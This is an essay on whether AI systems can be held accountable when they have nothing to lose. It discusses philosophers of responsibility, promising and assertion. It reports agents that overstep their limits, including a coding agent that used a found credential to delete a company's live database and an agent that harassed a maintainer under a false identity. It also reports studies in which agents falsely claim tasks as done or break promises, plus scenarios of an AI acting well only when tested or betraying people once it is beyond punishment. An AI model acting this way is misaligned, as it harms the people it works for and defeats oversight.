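# Vulnerability and Stakes as Conditions for Holding AI Systems Accountable

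## What it means to hold an agent accountable

An agent is accountable when it must answer to others for its conduct and may face consequences for it. Ministers are accountable to parliaments, surgeons to medical boards, and companies to courts. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be accountable too. A recurring objection is that people can repair such a system or switch it off but cannot hold it to account, because it has nothing to lose from a penalty.

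The question became practical with the spread of AI agents, systems built on an AI model that pursue goals over many steps with tools, memory and login credentials. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test version of the company's software when it ran into a credential problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage, which turned out to hold the live data. The backups were lost too, all within nine seconds.

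Jer Crane, the company's founder, asked the agent to explain itself. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and conceded that "you never asked me to delete anything". PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, and rental desks could not find the bookings of people standing in front of them, before the cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data. Neither report mentions any consequence for the agent, and it is hard to think what one could have been. Anyone who opened Cursor the next morning and picked the same model would have got the same abilities and the same tendency to guess, with no memory of the episode unless somebody had written it into the model's instructions.

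### The actor, the forum and the consequence

Much of the later work on AI borrows its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

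Most of these elements have some counterpart in the PocketOS affair. Crane was the forum, since he asked the agent for an account, got one, and passed judgement in a long public post. The obligation is less clear, because Bovens requires an actor that feels obliged to come forward, and the agent answered because it was prompted. The account is also open to doubt. Live Science points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation, so a fluent confession may not report what caused the deletion. The consequence, however, has no obvious counterpart. Crane wrote, "This isn't a story about one bad agent," and called his lawyers, who can pursue only people and companies.

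Scholars dispute whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks sanctions must be possible, because otherwise he sees no difference between being held to account and volunteering information. In his view, a forum that could impose sanctions but decides not to has still held the actor to account. He prefers the word "consequences" because he thinks "sanctions" sounds too formal and would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot penalise anyone but still get results. Consequences, for him, include fines, resignations, a ruined public image, and a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions.

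The operator of an AI agent, meaning the person or organisation that runs it, can block its decisions, revoke its credentials or rewrite its instructions. If those count as consequences, AI agents already face them. The objection therefore has to be about sanctions in a narrower sense, meaning burdens imposed on an agent because of what it did. It also has to require that the burden fall on the agent itself.

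Much of accountability seems to survive without a penalty for the agent, judging by an example in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), which argues for software agents that give and demand accounts. A supply robot arrives hours late in an earthquake zone, and a human operator asks why. The robot had given way to a casualty-rescue robot, then met a hazard that was missing from its map. It had not requested a new aerial survey because its rules allowed one only when the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator penalizes nobody but lowers the threshold to one hour, which should make the next delivery go better.

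This may be enough for someone who thinks accountability exists to help organisations learn. An objector will say it is only debugging by conversation. Cranefield and Oren cite Jonathan Fox's distinction between "soft" accountability, which consists in producing answers, and "hard" accountability, which adds the power to sanction and compensate. Their own argument relies on the hard kind at one point. They expect a rational agent to put more resources into the goals it is accountable for in order to avoid sanctions, which works only if the agent has a reason to avoid them.

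### Authorship, answers, penalties and debts

"Responsible" covers at least four relations, which are distinct in the PocketOS case. The agent was the author of the deletion, in the sense that its own processing selected the command and no human typed or requested it. It was also answerable, or appeared to be, because it could give reasons for its conduct and respond to criticism of it. Whether it was liable to sanction is disputed. Whether somebody owed PocketOS compensation is a separate question, because the duty to make good a loss often falls on a party that did nothing wrong, such as an insurer or the employer of a negligent worker.

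Cranefield and Oren, drawing on earlier work about public services, list sanction and compensation as separate remedies, alongside redress (putting the failure right) and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. Different parties can provide these remedies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, in November 2026 a Claude agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The agent blamed its "own carelessness", but the files were recovered through Dropbox.

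Moral accountability and legal liability need separate arguments. Compensation is mostly a legal matter, and a court can order it without blaming anyone. Whether people could rightly blame an AI agent therefore depends little on whether it has money, and having a bank account would not make it blameworthy.

Often, humans can be held accountable instead of the agent. But *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used a made-up human identity and nobody could find its operator, so the software was the only actor anyone could identify.

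The standard distinction for analyzing moral accountability comes from Gary Watson, who drew it in 1996, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains it in detail. Conduct is attributable to an agent when it comes from the agent's values and so shows where the agent stands. To hold one another accountable, people also make demands and, in Watson's phrase, "respond adversely" when someone fails to meet them. Adverse treatment burdens the person who receives it, so it has to be fair to them, and fairness may require conditions that attribution does not. Watson thinks, for instance, that a squalid upbringing might reduce the blame someone deserves even though the bad conduct is still fully attributable to them. Neil Levy summarizes the view as holding that someone is accountable for an action if sanctions are fairly applied to them because of it.

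This gives the objection a second basis. Bovens ties accountability to sanctions as a fact about institutions, while Watson ties it to them as a matter of what one may fairly do to a person. Antony Duff's chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* builds on Watson but separates answerability from liability, and adds that to answer for an act, a person needs certain capacities when questioned as well as when acting. A defendant who has since lost her reason may be unfit to answer for what she did when sane. The session that Crane questioned still had the record of its actions to draw on, which a fresh session would not have had.

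Some philosophers reject the extra conditions on accountability. Attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, hold that an agent can be held accountable for conduct simply because it reflects the agent's own judgements. Several of them understand blame as a kind of protest, and people can protest against a party they cannot hurt. Critics, including Levy, reply that this makes blame look like a bad mark on a report card. The dispute is unresolved. If the attributionists are right, the link between accountability and sanction is much weaker than the objection requires, at least in morality, though an AI system would still need judgements of its own that its conduct reflects.

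### Predicting a system as a rational agent

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He applies it to software in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett 2020), an essay first published in the 1990s. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. With its king under heavy attack, Deep Blue captured a stray pawn, a move no human watching would have dared to make. The move makes sense if we suppose that the machine wanted to win and had worked out that it had time. Dennett credits Deep Blue with the victory, not its designers, because they had not found the winning moves.

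He stops short of ascribing full moral responsibility, which he argues requires a system to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice and criticise how it operates. Deep Blue showed little sign of this capacity for reflection. He does not require pain or fear, and he notes that the legal idea of a guilty mind (*mens rea*) does not require feelings of guilt or remorse either, so a cold-blooded murderer is no less culpable for lacking them.

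Others doubt that the stance can establish responsibility at all. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a 2026 forum post, grants that talking about what a model wants predicts its behaviour well, but objects that such talk assumes there is someone who can be held answerable, which nobody has checked. A reply to the post puts the case in terms of loss, arguing that language models cannot make amends or be penalised, and have no ongoing existence as a coherent thing.

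### Weights, instances and backups

That reply rests on how such systems are built. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in files that anyone with access can copy exactly. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task, and a popular model runs as many instances at once. Ordinary use does not change the weights. Information an instance picks up is stored in the text of its session or in notes that its software saves for later. Ending an instance therefore does not affect the others, and deleting its notes does not change the model. An operator who kept a backup can also restore the notes.

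Dennett anticipated this point. He thought that once engineers had built one HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they could clone it by the thousands as easily as compact discs. He also classed the astronaut's disconnection of HAL as assault rather than murder, because the astronaut only removed the memory units and someone could plug them back in.

A backup does not cancel every loss, though. Railway's copies gave PocketOS its records back. They did not give back the 30 hours.

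### The objection step by step

The best-known statement of the objection is on a slide supposedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course: "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore it must never make a management decision. The date is plausible but unproven. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The person who posted it later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original, and IBM's corporate archive searched for the presentation without success. IBM's website now carries the line at the head of an article, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud), with the credit "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but that credit may only repeat what circulates online.

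The slide gives no reason for its first sentence, and people who work with AI today often don't give one either. In 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen and colleagues found a theme that was absent from the literature they had reviewed. They call it "categorical unsanctionability", meaning flat assertions that an actor cannot be sanctioned, with no explanation of why. Their own version is more detailed. They write that AI systems cannot be sued, punished or brought to feel remorse, and that no better engineering or regulation will change that. But these are very different incapacities. Feeling remorse depends on what kind of mind a system has, while being open to a lawsuit is a legal status, which companies have been given even though they have no minds of their own.

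Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be this:

1. An agent can be accountable only if it is liable to sanction.
2. An agent is liable to sanction only if it has a stake, something that it stands to lose through its own conduct.
3. Software that people can copy and restore has no stake.
4. So software that people can copy and restore cannot be accountable.

The conclusion follows if "stake" means the same thing each time it appears. That assumption is less secure than it looks, because people who insist on a stake want it to serve different purposes.

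Some writers think an agent needs something at stake for its commitments to be credible. A builder who puts down a deposit gives her client a reason to believe her, since she loses the money if she walks away. A party with nothing at risk can say the words of a promise without giving anyone grounds to rely on them, which is roughly Dennett's later complaint about robots that make promises. Others think the stake is what makes punishment deserved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen thinks resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and that thought is misplaced when its target cannot suffer. Economists and regulators tend to care about deterrence, since a penalty changes conduct only if the agent would rather avoid it. They call a party judgment-proof if it has too little to lose for a penalty to have its full effect.

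Credibility, desert and deterrence don't always occur together. A dog responds to threats, but few people think it deserves punishment. A prisoner who will never be released may deserve more punishment for a new crime, even though there is hardly anything left to threaten him with. A company can make its promises credible by posting a bond, without anyone supposing that it feels anything. Each reading of the second premise therefore needs its own test. A finding that AI agents change their behavior when threatened would be direct evidence about deterrence but would reveal little about desert.

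The kind of stake also matters. An agent has a felt stake in something if it would experience losing it as bad. It has a functional stake if the loss would set back its goals or its ability to act, whether or not it feels anything. Losing its credentials halfway through a job is a functional loss for an agent, and we can establish this without a theory of consciousness. Nobody knows how to determine whether any current system has felt stakes. Desert seems to be the reading of accountability most likely to require felt stakes. A threat may require only that the agent has a goal the penalty would frustrate.

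This gives some reason to doubt the third premise, because it is people who copy and restore software. Vulnerability here means being exposed to losses that the agent cannot undo or escape at will. HAL's memory units were intact, but they were, as Dennett notes, where HAL could not retrieve them, and the astronaut controlled whether HAL ever ran again.

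## Promises and assertions from a speaker with nothing at risk

### A robot that could sign a contract

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) described a challenge he had once set his students at Tufts University, which was to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, without a human owner backing it. The difficulty was that the robot had to have, and deserve, the legal status of a morally responsible agent, not that it had to understand the clauses or hold a pen. Small children lack that status even when they can write their names.

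Dennett thinks such robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise", because nobody could penalise them for breaking their word. He considers two penalties, confinement and dismantling. Confinement would hardly trouble an AI that has no urge to be anywhere else. Engineers could install such an urge, which he calls "artificial wanderlust", but a cunning AI that understood its own workings might find a way to ignore it or switch it off. Dismantling the hardware would not kill the AI if the information in its design and software survived.

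He then asks what would happen to human morality if people could back themselves up every week. Someone could dive off a high bridge without a bungee cord on Saturday, and Friday night's backup would come online on Sunday morning. The restored diver would not remember the fall but could enjoy watching the video.

That thought experiment is about death, but most promises were never backed by the threat of death. Suppose the diver had borrowed $500 on Thursday. Friday's copy would remember the loan, and the lender could still collect on Monday. The copy would not remember a loan made on Saturday morning, but the lender would still have the signed paper. Backups protect her life and most of her memories, but not her money or her friends' opinion of her. Dennett's argument therefore covers the two penalties he lists, and it would need another step to cover a robot that owned property or depended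 on its reputation.

Dennett also conflates responsibility with credibility. He asked his students for a robot that deserves to count as responsible, but he objects that nobody would have reason to believe its promises. A con artist with a long record is just as responsible for his promises even though nobody believes them.

Dennett doesn't rule out a machine that could qualify. He limits his point about backups to robots with digital software and memories, and he writes that artificial agents would lack human vulnerability and mortality "without special provision". Wanderlust that the AI could not remove would be one such provision. He warns that somebody might waive it, and he doesn't want anyone to build these agents at all. He would rather have intelligent tools, with operators licensed the way states license pharmacists, and bonded, so that the operators have something at stake.

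### The power to be sued

A robot would be better off if it were easier to punish. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why such exposure can help in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Textbooks list the right to sue and the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling asks who would want to be sued, and answers that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because the lender would have only its word that it would repay.

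Schelling argues that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him. But both know that the prisoner would have a strong incentive to talk once he was free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. By deliberately making himself vulnerable, the prisoner gives the kidnapper a reason to trust his promise and let him go.

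*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models a similar problem between people and an AI system. The humans halt the AI when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. This leaves both sides worse off, a loss that a credible promise from the AI would avoid.

Schelling's essay also weakens Dennett's conclusion, because it describes other ways to back a promise besides the threat of a lawsuit. A contractor with no assets may still be able to pledge its reputation, if other people know and care about it. Two parties who expect to keep dealing with each other can each rely on the other to value future business more than the gain from cheating once. If they have no future business, they can create some by dividing the deal into smaller steps. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other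 does. Whoever pays first risks the whole million. If they take turns paying instalments of $10,000, neither ever has more than $10,000 at risk, and either can stop as soon as the other does. Whoever pays last may still be tempted to skip the final instalment, but would save only $10,000 by doing so.

This requires a promisor who wants something that the other party can withhold, but it doesn't require a prison or a body. Dennett's objection would still apply to a robot that wanted nothing from anyone, but an AI agent that buys supplies for a client benefits from having suppliers who will deal with it again.

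The power to bind oneself also has drawbacks. Schelling notes that a secret ballot makes it hard for voters to sell their votes, because they can't prove how they voted, and that it protects other voters from threats for the same reason. An AI agent that couldn't commit itself would be a poor borrower, but it would also be less able to join in price-fixing.

### From promises to assertions

Ordinary statements also carry obligations. Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a speaker who tells a friend the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to that friend for this being true, and that the friend can ask for an apology or an excuse if it is false.

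The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They derive the need for sanctions from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the reasoning. Just as someone is playing chess only if the rules of chess are in force, a speaker is asserting only if the norms of assertion are in force for that speaker. Butlin and Viebahn hold that these norms are in force only if others can sanction the speaker for breaking them.

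The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is mild: people stop believing a speaker who keeps getting things wrong. For this to work, listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to that, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings shapes its behaviour, which may count as sensitivity. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that chatbots fail the third condition because they have no interests, so "nothing can be good or bad for them".

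The argument for the last condition uses the example of a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints. Yet it would be strange to say that pressing the button punishes the thermometer, or that the thermometer had been asserting anything.

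If they are right, a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours has misinformed her but has not told her anything in the way a friend would. She can rely on it as she relies on a clock. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) similarly connects honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, and so limits it to systems that people can appropriately treat as persons.

Whether an AI system has anything at stake depends largely on what counts as an interest. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its environment, and caring about one's environment doesn't obviously require feeling anything. Their examples were LaMDA and Sparrow, early chatbots from Google and DeepMind that mostly just talked. An AI agent that spends a month negotiating with suppliers is a harder case. If it misstates its client's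 budget and the suppliers stop believing it, it will do worse at its task, which gives it a functional stake in its own credibility. A defender of Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the client set the task and can cancel it tomorrow, after which the suppliers' distrust would do the agent no harm. That seems right for a goal that lasts only as long as the job, but it is less convincing for aims that the model acquired in training and would bring to every job.

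Deb Roy, a professor at MIT, argues in *Words Without Consequence* (The Atlantic, February 2026) that social sanctions, legal penalties and damage to a reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by what it says. MIT News quotes the passage, in which Roy finds no such agent in a language model. A liar's neighbours can shun him next week because he will still be there and will still want their company, but a chat session that gave somebody bad medical advice may never run again. Roy also worries that listeners are learning to accept "words without ownership".

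The claim that a model has nothing at risk is strongest for a single session. Over many sessions, a model can gain a reputation, because it has a name and users discuss it with each other. A model that becomes notorious for inventing court cases will lose customers, but the financial loss falls on the company selling it.

Chatbots might also fail to assert for a reason unrelated to penalties. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that speakers who give their word care about getting things right for the listener, and that this care is a form of respect. People in a joint undertaking must return such respect, because anyone who enjoys it without reciprocating is mooching. But nobody owes a present-day language model this respect, Almotahari argues, so the model cannot have been showing it. Someone who thought that a model did care about her questions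 would presumably reject the premise that nobody owes it this respect. Still, if Almotahari is right, giving a chatbot something to lose, such as a large bank deposit, would not be enough to let it give its word.

### Owners, toddlers and a cold dinner

An obvious reply is that the machine's owner makes the promise. Philip Nickel, who proposed a version of this view in 2013, compares the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for a bag of flour. The father is responsible for the request even though his daughter makes it. On this view, a company speaks through its chatbot, and companies have plenty to lose.

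Purchases already seem to work this way. In one of Löhr's examples, someone who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa has a contract with Amazon, so if socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. He thinks the account fails for most of what a more advanced assistant would say. He imagines a future Alexa that learns from its user at home. The user tells it to turn on the oven at exactly 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon had warned that the device would need time to learn, and its technicians find no fault. Alexa had accepted the instruction, but Amazon had not promised that the food would be cooked. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap", in which the user looks for someone who owed it to her in particular to keep the promise and finds nobody.

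The example depends heavily on Amazon's warning. Employers often have to answer for what their sales staff promise, even though they cannot predict every sentence, and lawmakers could treat chatbots the same way. That would settle who pays, but Löhr is interested in the relationship between speaker and listener, and the company would still not be the one who told her that dinner would be ready.

Williams and Bayne object more generally that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal, meaning a person or organisation whose speech it passes on. No one at the company has ever thought of most of the sentences it produces. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script asserts nothing herself. A proxy who is free to interpret, such as a press secretary, makes assertions about what her principal believes, and people can sanction her for getting it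 wrong. An advanced chatbot composes its own sentences, so it looks more like the press secretary, and we again have to ask what it has to lose.

Even when the owner can be trusted to keep the robot's promises, Dennett's challenge remains unmet, because he asked for a robot that can sign a contract on its own behalf. But a customer who wants her chocolate may not care whether the robot or its owner is bound by the promise.

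Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" She only partly understands the words, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, but she can learn when a parent tells her that what she calls a dinosaur is a rhinoceros. Chatbots also have some of the abilities that assertion involves. They switch between stating, asking and making things up on request, defend their claims, and often retract them when challenged. A thermometer does none of this, but Williams and Bayne think that if engineers gave it all these abilities, people would be less confident in denying that it makes even proto-assertions.

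This is a sensible description of a mixed case, and it may be enough for assertions, because listeners can discount a statement if they think the speaker is unreliable. Discounting works less well for contracts. Dennett brought up small children because they can't sign contracts, and a toddler's unreliable word does little harm partly because an adult is usually nearby to deal with the consequences.

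Löhr would rather broaden the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots. He argues that the alternative is to deny that chatbots speak at all, which would leave people with no language for what chatbots do. The choice seems less stark than that, because people say that a clock tells the time and that a sign warns of ice without expecting an apology from either. Broadening the concept also would not help much in the oven example, since Alexa can already apologise but the dinner is still cold.

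### Promises that AI agents make now

A penalty can give a promisor a reason to keep a promise but not the ability to keep it, which current AI agents often lack. A chatbot may answer "I will remind you tomorrow" when it cannot run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 293 requests for things that outlast the conversation, such as reminders and callbacks. Four small open models, with no tools and no information about their own situation, failed in 45.9% of responses, either promising what they could not do or reporting it as already done. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, although it also graded the responses. Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote, along with a few similar facts, cut their failures nearly in half.

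Having the right tool didn't solve everything. All five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder and then failed to set it.

Agents also break promises they could keep. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tracked 525 promises to send money or products in a business simulation. The agents kept only 31.5% of the promises in neutral emails but 56.9% of those in emails the researchers had classed as misaligned, so keeping a promise seems to be weak evidence of good intentions. The second figure is rough because the misaligned group contained only 58 promises, but all four models with enough data showed the same pattern.

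*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) placed frontier models in six one-shot games designed so that breaking a promise carried no penalty beyond its effect on the game's payoff. Each agent's intended move became public, and the agent then chose its real move in private. The models readily broke the promises for their own gain. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were going back on commitments somebody else had made in their name, which many people would also do.

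A promise also gives its recipient a special standing, because normally only she can release the promisor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether AI models respect this standing in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after the recipient had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. A threat of punishment might make such an agent more obedient, but it already errs by obeying whoever spoke last.

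### Keeping one's word without a penalty

Many human promises carry no penalty if broken. People carry out the wishes of a dying friend even when nobody else heard the conversation. In the comics, the citizens of Metropolis could hardly imprison Superman, but they generally believe him because they think they know his character. A promise from an AI system might likewise rest on settled values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) envisages AI agents that negotiate by making value-based commitments to one another, but it lists as an open problem how to prevent manipulation by agents that only pretend to have principles.

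A bank can lend to someone it thinks is dishonest, provided the house is worth more than the loan, because it can take the house if the borrower defaults. If no such penalty is available, the bank has to know something about the borrower's character.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this is hopeless in the case that worries them most. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a young AI that is indifferent to people, who can still shut it down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have no practical reason to keep its word, because by then nobody could punish it. Dennett's Superman comparison also describes an AI that is beyond punishment,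 but because it has backups rather than because it is too powerful.

They don't expect it to have a sense of honour either. In their account, humans evolved one because a reputation for keeping promises is useful in the long run, and natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than an ability to work out when reputation mattered. They doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, will produce the same distaste. They add that even people often abandon honour when dealing with a much weaker side, and cite the treaties that European powers broke with Native Americans.

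Even if the AI did manage to bind itself, people could not tell. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. She should buy only if she thinks the car has more than an 80% chance of working. If the salesman can see that she knows nothing about cars, he will offer her the broken ones.

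Yudkowsky and Soares's own research shows how promises could work without penalties. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Their institute, MIRI, wrote a program called FairBot that can read its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Any two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if their programmers used different languages and neither program faces a penalty afterwards. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't read an AI this way, and would be even less able to read the superintelligence it might become.

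So they agree that an agent's makeup could support a promise, provided the other side can check that makeup. They predict that training won't produce anything like honour, but accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals. They deny that such an AI could bind its smarter successor, any more than a promise made at age four binds most adults. A milder version of the problem already exists, because a company can retrain or replace a model and leave the new version with promises that the old one made.

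Copying may make it easier to check whether a model is reliable. Engineers can put identical copies of a model through the same temptation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a future business partner before signing a contract. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, and a model that can recognise a test could behave well only when it is being tested.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold people to the same standard. In 2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some users made the promise without intending to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think those users were wrong, even though ChatGPT couldn't sue them and, in their view, probably isn't sentient.

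## Whether accountability requires the capacity to suffer

A lender doesn't need a borrower who can suffer, because a deposit or a good record will protect her money. Punishment is harder to separate from suffering. Many people think that something without feelings can't be punished, and that something that can't be punished isn't responsible for what it does.

### Who answers for the surrendering soldiers

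Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives a well-known version of this argument. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The bombing isn't a mistake. Using Dennett's intentional stance, he suggests that the aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or may have wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he asks who should be charged for the bombing.

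The programmers may have warned the air force that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they could not predict or control what it learned to do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted some risk by sending the aircraft out, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will go astray. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for those choices.

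Sparrow argues that we cannot hold a machine morally responsible. In his view, holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing them. Punishment has to make its target suffer, and although we can imagine doing many things to a machine, it is hard to imagine the machine suffering as a result.

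Sparrow considers how an army might punish an intelligent robot. The robot would probably have internal states that work like desires, and he allows that frustrating them "might" serve as punishment. The army could also dock its wages if it earned any, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. He thinks all this might satisfy our need for revenge but would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way we found morally compelling. A grieving relative would not accept that a robot had suffered enough because it had been unable to log on and play chess. Sparrow adds that for the treatment to count as punishment, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it recompense if we later learned it was innocent.

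The army wanted robots so that it could fight without losing soldiers. A robot that passed this test would be no use to it, because the army would have to mourn the robot as a soldier. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever pass, but he doesn't try to prove it. He also doesn't think the capacity to suffer is enough for accountability. Child soldiers can suffer, but he thinks it would be wrong to punish them because they cannot understand how the punishment is connected to what they did.

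Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of this. They point out that someone facing a whipping gets a mouth guard but no anaesthetic, because he is meant to feel the pain. They also argue that correcting a murderous robot's program would not be enough, since it might prevent the next atrocity but would leave the first unpunished. Their solution is for a senior officer or politician to volunteer to sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robots do, in return for the prestige of the office.

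The volunteer would give the relatives someone to punish, but she didn't decide to bomb anyone. Like someone who guarantees a friend's loan, she has agreed to accept the consequences if things go wrong, and she may have to face them.

### Wanting someone to suffer

People may want to punish someone for what a robot did even if nobody deserves it. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, argues that this will become a common problem. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so, and match the penalty to the offender's blame even if they say they prefer deterrence. As robots do more of the world's work, he argues, they will cause more of its injuries, and the victims will look for a culprit. But the robots will lack the mental capacities that culpability requires, and the manufacturers will have neither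 intended the injuries nor been reckless about them, so there will be no fitting target for retribution.

Lawmakers can ensure that victims receive compensation by setting up insurance funds, or by making manufacturers pay whether or not they were at fault. But compensation will not satisfy a victim who wants the culprit to suffer.

Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution would see no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries that people might scapegoat a programmer who did nothing wrong, or the robot. In one study he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and in another they held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. A company could draw attention away from itself by building robots that look like good targets for blame.

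Danaher's evidence is about what the public will want, so it can't establish what a machine could deserve. Unlike Sparrow, he rules robots out because he doubts that they have the kind of beliefs and intentions that guilt requires, which is a broader doubt about their minds than whether they can feel pain. He also defines retributive punishment more loosely, as suffering "some harm or setback to interests", which might cover losses that nobody feels.

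### Understanding pain without having felt it

Feeling might also matter before any question of punishment comes up, because an agent may need it to understand what it is doing. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures giving to charity and betraying their friends without feeling joy or guilt. She thinks algorithms are rather like them, and that neither can be a moral agent.

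Part of Véliz's case is close to Sparrow's. Locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", she writes, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. But her main argument doesn't depend on punishment. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain would move its foot for that reason. In her view, an unfeeling machine could have "values" only in the sense of a list of items with a number next to each.

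Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. Her examples included advertising software that finds vulnerable people for worthless colleges and cannot quit in disgust. People now routinely change what a language model does by giving it reasons, and models refuse some requests on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that the reasons don't move the model, however it behaves, because nothing moves a thing without feelings. This would be consistent, but she could then no longer cite machines' behaviour as evidence for her view.

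In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers cannot make the robot conscious, but Semler argues that they could still give it the main capacities that moral agency requires.

A moral agent needs the capacity to act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in wanting it. Semler prefers to define a desire by its function, which is to combine with beliefs to produce action. A moral agent also needs moral concepts. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing pain is wrong, without knowing what pain is like. A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons, which means noticing them, counting them for or against an action, and acting differently when they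 change. It also needs moral understanding, which Semler describes as the ability to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to a new case.

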